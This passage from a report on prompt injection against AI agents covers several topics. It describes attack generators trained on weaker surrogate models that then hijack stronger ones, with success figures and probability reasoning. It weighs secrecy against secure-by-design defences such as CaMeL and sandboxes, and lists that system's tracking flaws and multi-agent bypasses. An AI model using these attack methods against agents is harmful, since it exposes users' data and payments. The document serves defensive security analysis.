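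Yin and colleagues tried to train a generator directly against two recent OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, and got nowhere. Reinforcement learning compares attacks that worked with attacks that failed, and none worked. If each of K injections for a task succeeds with probability s, the chance that a group of K contains at least one success and one failure is

1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

With K = 10, only about 1% of groups give the generator any training signal when the success rate is 0.1%, compared with about 65% when it is 10%.

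They solved this by training the generator against easier models first. It practised on GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra, and reached a success rate of 45.0% against Terra within ten attempts. The results depended heavily on the practice model. Starting with GPT-5-nano gave a success rate of 87.5% against Luna within ten attempts, while starting with the weaker GPT-4o-mini gave 1.4%. Going straight from GPT-5-nano to Terra gave 1.6%. As in the competition, success against a weak model carried over very little to a strong one, unless there were steps in between.

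The researchers then tested the generator, without further training, on six models not used in its training. They used AgentDyn, a test with 560 cases of indirect injection involving shopping, GitHub and daily tasks.

| Target | Success per attempt | Success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 6.6% | 21.8% |
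| DeepSeek-v4-flash-0731 | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with SecOPD | 49.0% | 87.1% |

Before training, the same generator scored 0% within ten attempts on five of these models and 0.2% on the sixth. The last row is notable because that model was trained with SecOPD, a method designed to resist adaptive injections, and a standard attack succeeded against it only 3.6% of the time.

This is the strongest evidence so far that an attacker can develop prompt injections without access to the target model. But the generator had trained on the GitHub part of the test, where it succeeded in 80.0% of cases against GPT-6-Luna within ten attempts, compared with 15.0% in the shopping part. It also had each user's request and the surrounding material, which an outsider often wouldn't know. The attack did transfer to AgentDojo, a benchmark the generator had never trained on, where it succeeded against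 Terra in 29.9% of cases within ten attempts.

The researchers did all of this without leaked code, using public interfaces and seeing only whether each attack worked. A transferred generator is also a better starting point for further training. After more training on Muse-Spark-1.2, the generator's success rate within ten attempts rose from 35.5% to 82.3%. The improved generator reached 73.9% on the next version, Muse-Spark-1.3, without any training on it, although Meta had reported that this version was more resistant to injections.

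Jailbreak research finds the same kind of transfer. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) trained a program to choose combinations of attack instructions against Llama 3 and then used it on Mistral. Its success rate there was 86% to 98% of that of a program trained on Mistral itself. In *DACE* (2026), a generator trained only with open models beat its untrained version in all eight comparisons on two closed frontier models.

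### Working out the odds

The overall chance of success with a surrogate is a product:

P(works on both) = P(works on surrogate) × P(works on target | worked on surrogate)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker writes 1,000 draft injections, that 300 of them work on the surrogate, and that 60 of those 300 also work on the target. The share of drafts that work on both is 0.30 × 0.20 = 6%.

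The attacker sends only the drafts that passed on the surrogate, and each has a 20% chance of working on the target. The surrogate's value depends on how many of the 700 drafts that failed on it would also have worked on the target. If 14 would have, then 74 of the 1,000 drafts work, and drafts sent at random would have succeeded 7.4% of the time, so the surrogate has nearly tripled the success rate. If 140 would have, random drafts would also have succeeded 20% of the time, and the surrogate has contributed nothing. The transfer rate is the same in both cases and doesn't show whether the surrogate helped, which is why the comparison with unoptimised text in the test by Li and colleagues is important.

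Now suppose the attacker sends ten of the filtered drafts. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one works would be

1 − (1 − 0.20)^10 ≈ 89%

But a 20% average can also arise if the target is vulnerable in only a quarter of situations and each draft works 80% of the time in those (0.25 × 0.80 = 20%). Ten attempts then succeed only about 25% of the time, because all ten fail in the other three quarters of situations. In the vulnerable situations, the first or second draft usually works.

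Real results fall between these extremes. Yin and colleagues' generator succeeded in 21.4% of single attempts on GPT-6-Luna. If ten attempts at that rate were independent, at least one would succeed in 91% of cases, but the measured figure was 47.3%. In the cases where at least one attempt succeeded, about 45% of attempts did. Each attempt also involves some luck, since many successful attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues replayed them on the same models.

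Injection attempts resemble each other because they face the same model, user task and permission checks, and often because one generator wrote them all. Filtering them through a surrogate can make them even more alike by keeping only the drafts that exploit the surrogate's main weakness. If the surrogate tends to follow instructions that cite a false deadline, the attacker may end up with ten differently worded deadlines, all of which will fail against a target that ignores deadlines.

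## Secrecy as a defence, and designs that do not depend on it

A developer can choose how much to reveal about its own system, and keeping the design private may slow attackers down, although it can't stop them from practising on other companies' models. The question of whether to rely on this kind of secrecy is much older than language models.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if it fell into enemy hands. Armies lose equipment and spies copy manuals, so he wanted the protection to depend on the key, a short secret that its users can change whenever they like.

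The principle allows a developer to keep a design private, but not to count that privacy as part of the protection. The system must still be secure if the design comes out. People sometimes quote the principle as an argument for publishing everything, which it doesn't require.

The principle does not fit language models well, because most defences against prompt injection have no key. A model trained to resist injections, for example, contains no short random number that the developer could replace after a leak. MELON, the defence that runs an agent a second time with a dummy request, can keep that request secret, but the request is part of the design. The search attack beat MELON more often when the attacker knew how the defence worked.

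### The case for secrecy

One argument for secrecy is that an attacker who can't read the permission checks has to discover them by trial and error, which takes more work. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* provides some evidence for this, since it often could not establish which protections closed-source products had, and an attacker would presumably have similar trouble.

A coding agent's harness runs on the customer's computer, where anyone can reverse-engineer it. *IterInject* recovered Claude Code's prompts and message formats by intercepting its traffic. Secrecy is a more realistic barrier for code that stays on the provider's servers, such as a classifier that screens inputs.

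The extra expense also matters less when attacks are cheap. If secrecy tripled the cost of a typical successful attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro in the *SecPO* tests, the attack would still cost less than three dollars. A threefold increase might deter some attackers from targeting GPT-5.5, against which most searches failed.

Another argument for secrecy is that it forces attackers to send queries, which the provider can log, limit and cut off. This is a good reason to protect weights but a poor one to protect harness code, because someone who has the harness still has to query the real model.

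Even keeping weights secret gives only partial protection, because attacks already succeed without them. The search attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro typically needed so few attempts that a provider would struggle to spot them among a normal customer's requests. Attackers can also spread their queries over many accounts, as Anthropic says its competitors did. The final injection never passes through the attacker's account, because the victim's agent reads it.

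Secrecy may also give a developer time to find and repair flaws before attackers discover them, but this helps only if the developer uses the time. Before Adversa AI published the deny-rule flaw, Anthropic reportedly had a working fix that it had not enabled for customers. Secrecy kept customers from seeing the flaw, so they could not press Anthropic to fix it.

Disclosure also helps defenders, because it lets outsiders find flaws and report them, as Adversa did two days after the leak. Malicious readers get the same code and don't report what they find, so the net effect depends on who reads it first and how fast the developer fixes the flaws.

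A leak is probably worse in this respect than publishing the code from the start, because the developer hasn't prepared for it. A company that plans to publish can first remove passwords, clean up embarrassing comments and fix the obvious flaws.

### Public harnesses beside a leaked one

OpenAI and Google chose to publish the harness code of Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. If readable code greatly helped attackers, these agents should be noticeably easier to hijack than Claude Code, whose code was meant to be private.

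In *AutoRedClaw*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested Codex and Claude Code but not Gemini CLI. Their program uses a language model to invent a user's task, an attack on it, and the files and web pages needed for both. It then tries each case on a trial agent and keeps those that work. Of the 330 cases in the resulting benchmark, 30 are ordinary indirect injections. The rest involve files that an agent loads again in later sessions, such as standing instructions and skills.

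| Test | Codex with GPT-5.4: attacks succeeded | Codex: user tasks completed | Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5: attacks succeeded | Claude Code: user tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary injection (30 cases) | 23.3% | 70.0% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| Getting the agent to save malicious instructions (60 cases) | 65.0% | 61.7% | 26.7% | 56.7% |
| Getting it to act on instructions already saved (60 cases) | 65.0% | 81.7% | 21.7% | 50.0% |

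Ordinary injection succeeded in seven of 30 cases against Codex and five of 30 against Claude Code, a difference that could easily be chance. The other gaps are too large to dismiss as chance, but they don't show that secrecy protected Claude Code either.

The two harnesses ran different models, which could explain part of the difference. Claude Code also completed fewer of the users' tasks, and an agent that gives up early won't complete the attacker's task either.

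More importantly, the attacks did not use either harness's code. Li and colleagues told the attack generator to treat the target as a black box and assume no knowledge of hidden prompts, internal defences or how the tools work, so published code could not have helped it. Claude Code's source had also been circulating for months by then, so the comparison isn't really between an open harness and a closed one.

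The results suggest that the harness's design matters a lot. When both harnesses ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, attempts to plant malicious instructions succeeded 62.0% of the time in OpenClaw and 6.0% of the time in SeClaw, which was built with security in mind. SeClaw also completed fewer user tasks, 50.0% compared with OpenClaw's 76.0%.

The open-source harness that Gore built is a smaller example of security without secrecy. It has a sandbox, a scanner for downloaded skills and restrictions on tools, and it scored as well as the best securely configured commercial agent on his 23 tests. The tests checked only whether each control worked at a basic level, so they provide little evidence about how the harness would withstand a determined attacker who has read the code.

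### Least privilege and checks that refuse

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. An agent that summarises email, for example, doesn't need permission to send any. An attacker who learns of this restriction can skip requests to send mail, but knowing about it doesn't give the agent access to the sending tool.

Progent applies the idea to each request separately. According to *Evolution Under Fire* (2026), it has a model write a policy from the user's request before the agent reads any outside text, then enforces that policy on later tool calls. The policy can still allow too much. For example, an agent asked to pay a bill must be able to make payments.

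An operating-system sandbox sets limits from outside the agent. The one that Gore used cannot be loosened during a session, even by the model or an injected instruction, and it also restricts any program that the agent starts.

However, a sandbox of this kind has little information about the purpose of an action. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if the rules allow an agent to send email, an injection can still make it send private data in a plausible message. To prevent that, the system needs to track where the data came from and who is supposed to receive it.

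Security checks also need a rule for whether to let an action proceed ("fail open") or refuse it ("fail closed") when they can't decide. In the Adversa flaw, Claude Code asked the user to approve overlong commands instead of refusing them. If the check had failed closed, an attacker who knew the size limit could only have caused a refusal.

The same distinction applies to lists of allowed and forbidden commands. If the developer forgets a dangerous command, a list of allowed commands blocks it, while a list of forbidden commands permits it. But an allowed command can be powerful enough to bypass the list, as when Qwen Code's agent ran a blocked program through the Python interpreter.

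*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) takes refusal further with a programming language's type system, the rules a compiler uses to check that a program's parts fit together. The agent writes its actions as a program, in which private documents appear as values marked "classified". The compiler rejects any program that might send a classified value back to the untrusted model. If the agent summarises a private contract, the user sees the summary and the agent sees only a row of asterisks. The checks don't depend on recognising an injection, so more convincing wording doesn't help an attacker.

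### How CaMeL works

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed the best-known design of this kind in the Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Their system, CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), builds on an idea that the software developer Simon Willison published in 2023.

Willison proposed using two language models. A privileged model reads the user's request and decides which tools to call, but never sees outside text. A quarantined model reads the outside text but has no tools. It might extract a date from an email, and the privileged model would refer to the result by a label such as "$date" without reading it.

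Willison (2025) acknowledges in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that his original idea had a gap. Suppose the user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder. The quarantined model can't send anything, but an injection in the email could make it return the attacker's address as Bob's. The privileged model's plan, though proper, would then send the reminder to the attacker.

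CaMeL closes the gap by tracking where each value comes from:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python.
2. A custom interpreter runs the program one step at a time, calling tools and passing outside text to the quarantined model.
3. The interpreter attaches tags, called capabilities, to each value. They record its sources and who may read it. An address taken from an email carries the email's tags.
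4. Before a sensitive tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. It might allow a message to a known contact but ask the user about an address that came from an untrusted email.

If the user asks for a summary of the caterer's email described at the beginning, the program fetches the email, has the quarantined model summarise it, and displays the result. Unlike with an ordinary agent, the caterer's request can't cause a calendar entry, because no step adds one. At worst, an injection makes the summary misleading.

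### What CaMeL guarantees

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call the central guarantee control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent can follow only a plan determined by the user's request and other trusted information, such as the descriptions of its tools. Outside text can select among the plan's existing branches but can't add new ones.

The earlier notation makes it clear why this guarantee doesn't depend on secrecy. Against an ordinary agent, the attacker looks for text x_adv that raises

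P_θ(y* | C(x_fixed, x_adv))

When CaMeL's privileged model first writes its plan, the corresponding probability is

P_θ(plan | x_fixed)

The model's plan no longer depends on the attacker's text. Someone who stole the weights, prompts and source code could work out which plan the model would probably write, but would have no input through which to change it.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, notes that CaMeL's guarantee assumes a trustworthy request and correct policies. If a user pastes a hostile paragraph into the request, CaMeL treats it as the user's own words. Several data transfers that the policies allow individually may also combine into one that nobody intended.

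CaMeL also can't follow instructions in outside text, even when the user wants it to. If a user says "do whatever the caterer needs", the right plan depends on the caterer's email, but the privileged model has to write the plan before the system reads it. The model can prepare for a few likely requests, but not for all of them.

### Results on AgentDojo

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that two injections succeeded in CaMeL's original AgentDojo tests. In one, the user had asked the agent to make a payment by following the instructions in a document, which the attacker had changed. CaMeL's designers considered this attack outside the threats CaMeL was meant to stop. In the other, the agent quoted a hotel review word for word, and AgentDojo counted the quotation as a successful attack.

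Later researchers also found very few successful attacks on CaMeL, but it completed far fewer tasks than the systems they compared it with. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL on all of AgentDojo to compare it with the researchers' own defence, SecureClaw. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the banking tasks, with and without its policy checks.

| Test | Comparison system | User tasks completed by comparison system | User tasks completed by CaMeL with policies | Successful attacks on CaMeL with policies |
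|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of AgentDojo | SecureClaw | 60.8% | 29.9% | 0 of 629 |
| Banking, GPT-5.2 | CaMeL without policies | 66.7% | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| Banking, MiMo-v2.5 | CaMeL without policies | 70.8% | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

The SecureClaw run used an adapted version of CaMeL, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of each tool's output to get reasonable results, because the privileged model writes code to handle that output before the tool produces it.

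In the banking tests, separating the two models provided most of the protection. With policies off, only five attacks succeeded in 622 completed runs. In about two-thirds of the cases, the user's task doesn't require the tools the attacker needs, so a plan written in advance normally won't include them. The policies stopped the remaining attacks but also blocked nearly half of the tasks that CaMeL could otherwise complete.

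These results come from AgentDojo's stock attacks, so they may understate the benefit of the policies. An attacker who knew that the policies were off could concentrate on corrupting data instead of adding actions, for example by replacing the account number in an invoice that the user wants to pay.

In two of the five successful attacks, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, and the privileged model wrote a program that could call any tool the file named. The program recreated an ordinary, vulnerable agent inside CaMeL, and only the policies could have prevented the attacks.

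The loss of usefulness may shrink as models improve. On AssetOpsBench, a test in which several agents work together, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points.

### Policies, approvals and tracking errors

Someone has to write CaMeL's policies and keep them up to date. Willison, who otherwise welcomed the design, was nervous about requiring ordinary users to think about security policies. If the policies are too strict, the system asks for approval so often that people start agreeing without reading. He still argues for accepting some of this burden, because a filter that catches 99% of injections fails once attackers find the other 1%, and they will look for it.

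Garby and colleagues found errors in how CaMeL's interpreter tracks data. For example, a program might start with a public note that says "rich" and erase it if a secret account balance is low. CaMeL marks a variable as secret only when a step that depends on secret data changes it. When the balance is high, the program skips the erasing step, so the note stays public even though it reveals that the balance is high.

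A second gap is in the ordinary Python code around the interpreter, which retries when a program fails. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about secret data, and the outer code does not track these leaks. Twenty such facts can identify one balance among about a million (2^20). On these retries, the privileged model also receives error messages that may depend on outside data. CaMeL censors these messages, but without a formal guarantee.

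These are weaknesses in the tracking, not reports of actual thefts. To use either gap, an attacker would need the privileged model to write a suitable program, and attackers normally can't influence what it writes. But the gaps show that a "secure by design" system can still depend on getting every detail of the code right. Garby and colleagues could find them because CaMeL's code is public, as supporters of disclosure would predict.

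Their alternative, LLMbda, is a small programming language with a machine-checked proof that, roughly, data an observer isn't allowed to see can't change the probabilities of what the observer does see, though it may affect whether the program finishes. An agent written in the language completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

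Part of that usefulness comes from letting the agent declare some outside data trustworthy when it writes its plan. Both successful attacks relied on this. As in CaMeL's original tests, the user had told the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file. No system that tracks only where data came from can prevent this, because the original file and its replacement come from the same place.

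### Several agents, and agents that use a screen

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when agents pass work to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues had three CaMeL agents summarise a database of job applicants and send the summary to a colleague. One agent read the database, one coordinated, and one sent messages. An injection in the database could not change the first two agents' plans, but the coordinator put the summary inside its instruction to the third agent. The third agent treated the whole instruction as coming from its user and also sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

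Their repair gives each agent one channel for instructions and another for data, and the interpreter refuses to put anything from a tool into the first. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% with no CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent running CaMeL separately, and zero with the repair. (GPT-5.5 scored zero even without CaMeL, so these stock attacks can't show how much the design would protect the strongest models.)

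Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because they normally look at the screen before choosing each action. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the privileged model write a complete plan in advance, with branches for whatever might appear. These plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of unprotected frontier models.

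The attacker can still try to send the agent down the wrong branch of its plan. Many plans begin by closing a website's cookie notice, so Foerster and colleagues put a fake notice inside an advertisement. The plan ran exactly as written, but the agent clicked on the fake notice, which led to the attacker's site.

A leaked system prompt could help with this kind of attack. The researchers put routines such as handling cookie notices in the prompt so that the privileged model would not have to generate them each time. Anyone who read a leaked copy would know which steps to expect in almost every plan. Foerster and colleagues assume an attacker who can already roughly predict the plans, so they at least evaluate the design against a well-informed one.

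All these systems give up some flexibility in return for a limit that clever wording can't remove. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere that proposes designs that deliberately prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks". This restriction will suit a bank's payment assistant better than a programmer's general-purpose agent.

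### What to do after a leak

After a leak, the developer first needs a list of what got out, including which version and whether earlier releases had the same problem. The list should separate prompts, permission checks, classifier rules, unreleased features, passwords and weights rather than group them as "source code", since each calls for a different response. It should also note what customers could already extract, so that the developer doesn't waste time protecting prompts that were never private.

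Passwords, access keys and signing keys come next, because an attacker can use them immediately, without prompt injection. The developer has to cancel the old ones, not just delete them from the code, because takedown notices won't recover every copy. Any hidden marker or dummy request that a defence relies on also needs replacing, preferably with a new one that the system generates for each session.

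The developer should then read the leaked code as an attacker would. Comments, internal ticket numbers and finished fixes that nobody has enabled can reveal known weaknesses, and in Claude Code they pointed to a real one. The developer should state in the release notes which version fixes which flaw, because customers can't tell whether they are safe if a fix is listed only as "improvements". It should also warn customers about fake copies, which caused the clearest harm after the Claude Code leak.

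Finally, the developer should test the system again with attackers who have the leaked files. A low attack success rate on a standard benchmark isn't enough, because the rate can be much higher in another setting. Li and colleagues found that attacks on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded no more than 1% of the time on AgentDojo, but over 60% of the time in OpenClaw when they were designed to plant lasting instructions. Comparing the results with those of a second group of testers, who have the same goals and budget but not the files, would show how much the leak helped.

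### Why weights are not like keys

A developer can follow all of this advice after its harness code leaks. Leaked weights are a different problem because they can't be replaced quickly. A computer can replace a typical 32-byte encryption key in far less than a second. The new key works just as well, and knowing the old one doesn't help anyone guess it. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, and every parameter is set by training.

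Training a replacement from scratch takes a great deal of data and computing power. Fine-tuning the leaked model takes much less of both, but the result is closely related to the model the attacker has, so an attack developed on the old version may well work on the new one. Yin and colleagues' generator, for example, was trained against one version of Muse-Spark and still usually succeeded against the next version within ten attempts.

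Replacing a model's weights also disrupts customers in a way that replacing an encryption key does not. New weights can change the model's answers, break tools that depended on the old behaviour and require another round of safety tests. A developer therefore has good reasons to delay the replacement, which gives the attacker more time.

The developer can quickly change everything around the model. It can remove tools that a task doesn't need, tighten the sandbox, or require approval for money transfers. An attacker with the weights may be able to make the model request almost anything, but these restrictions determine which requests the system carries out.
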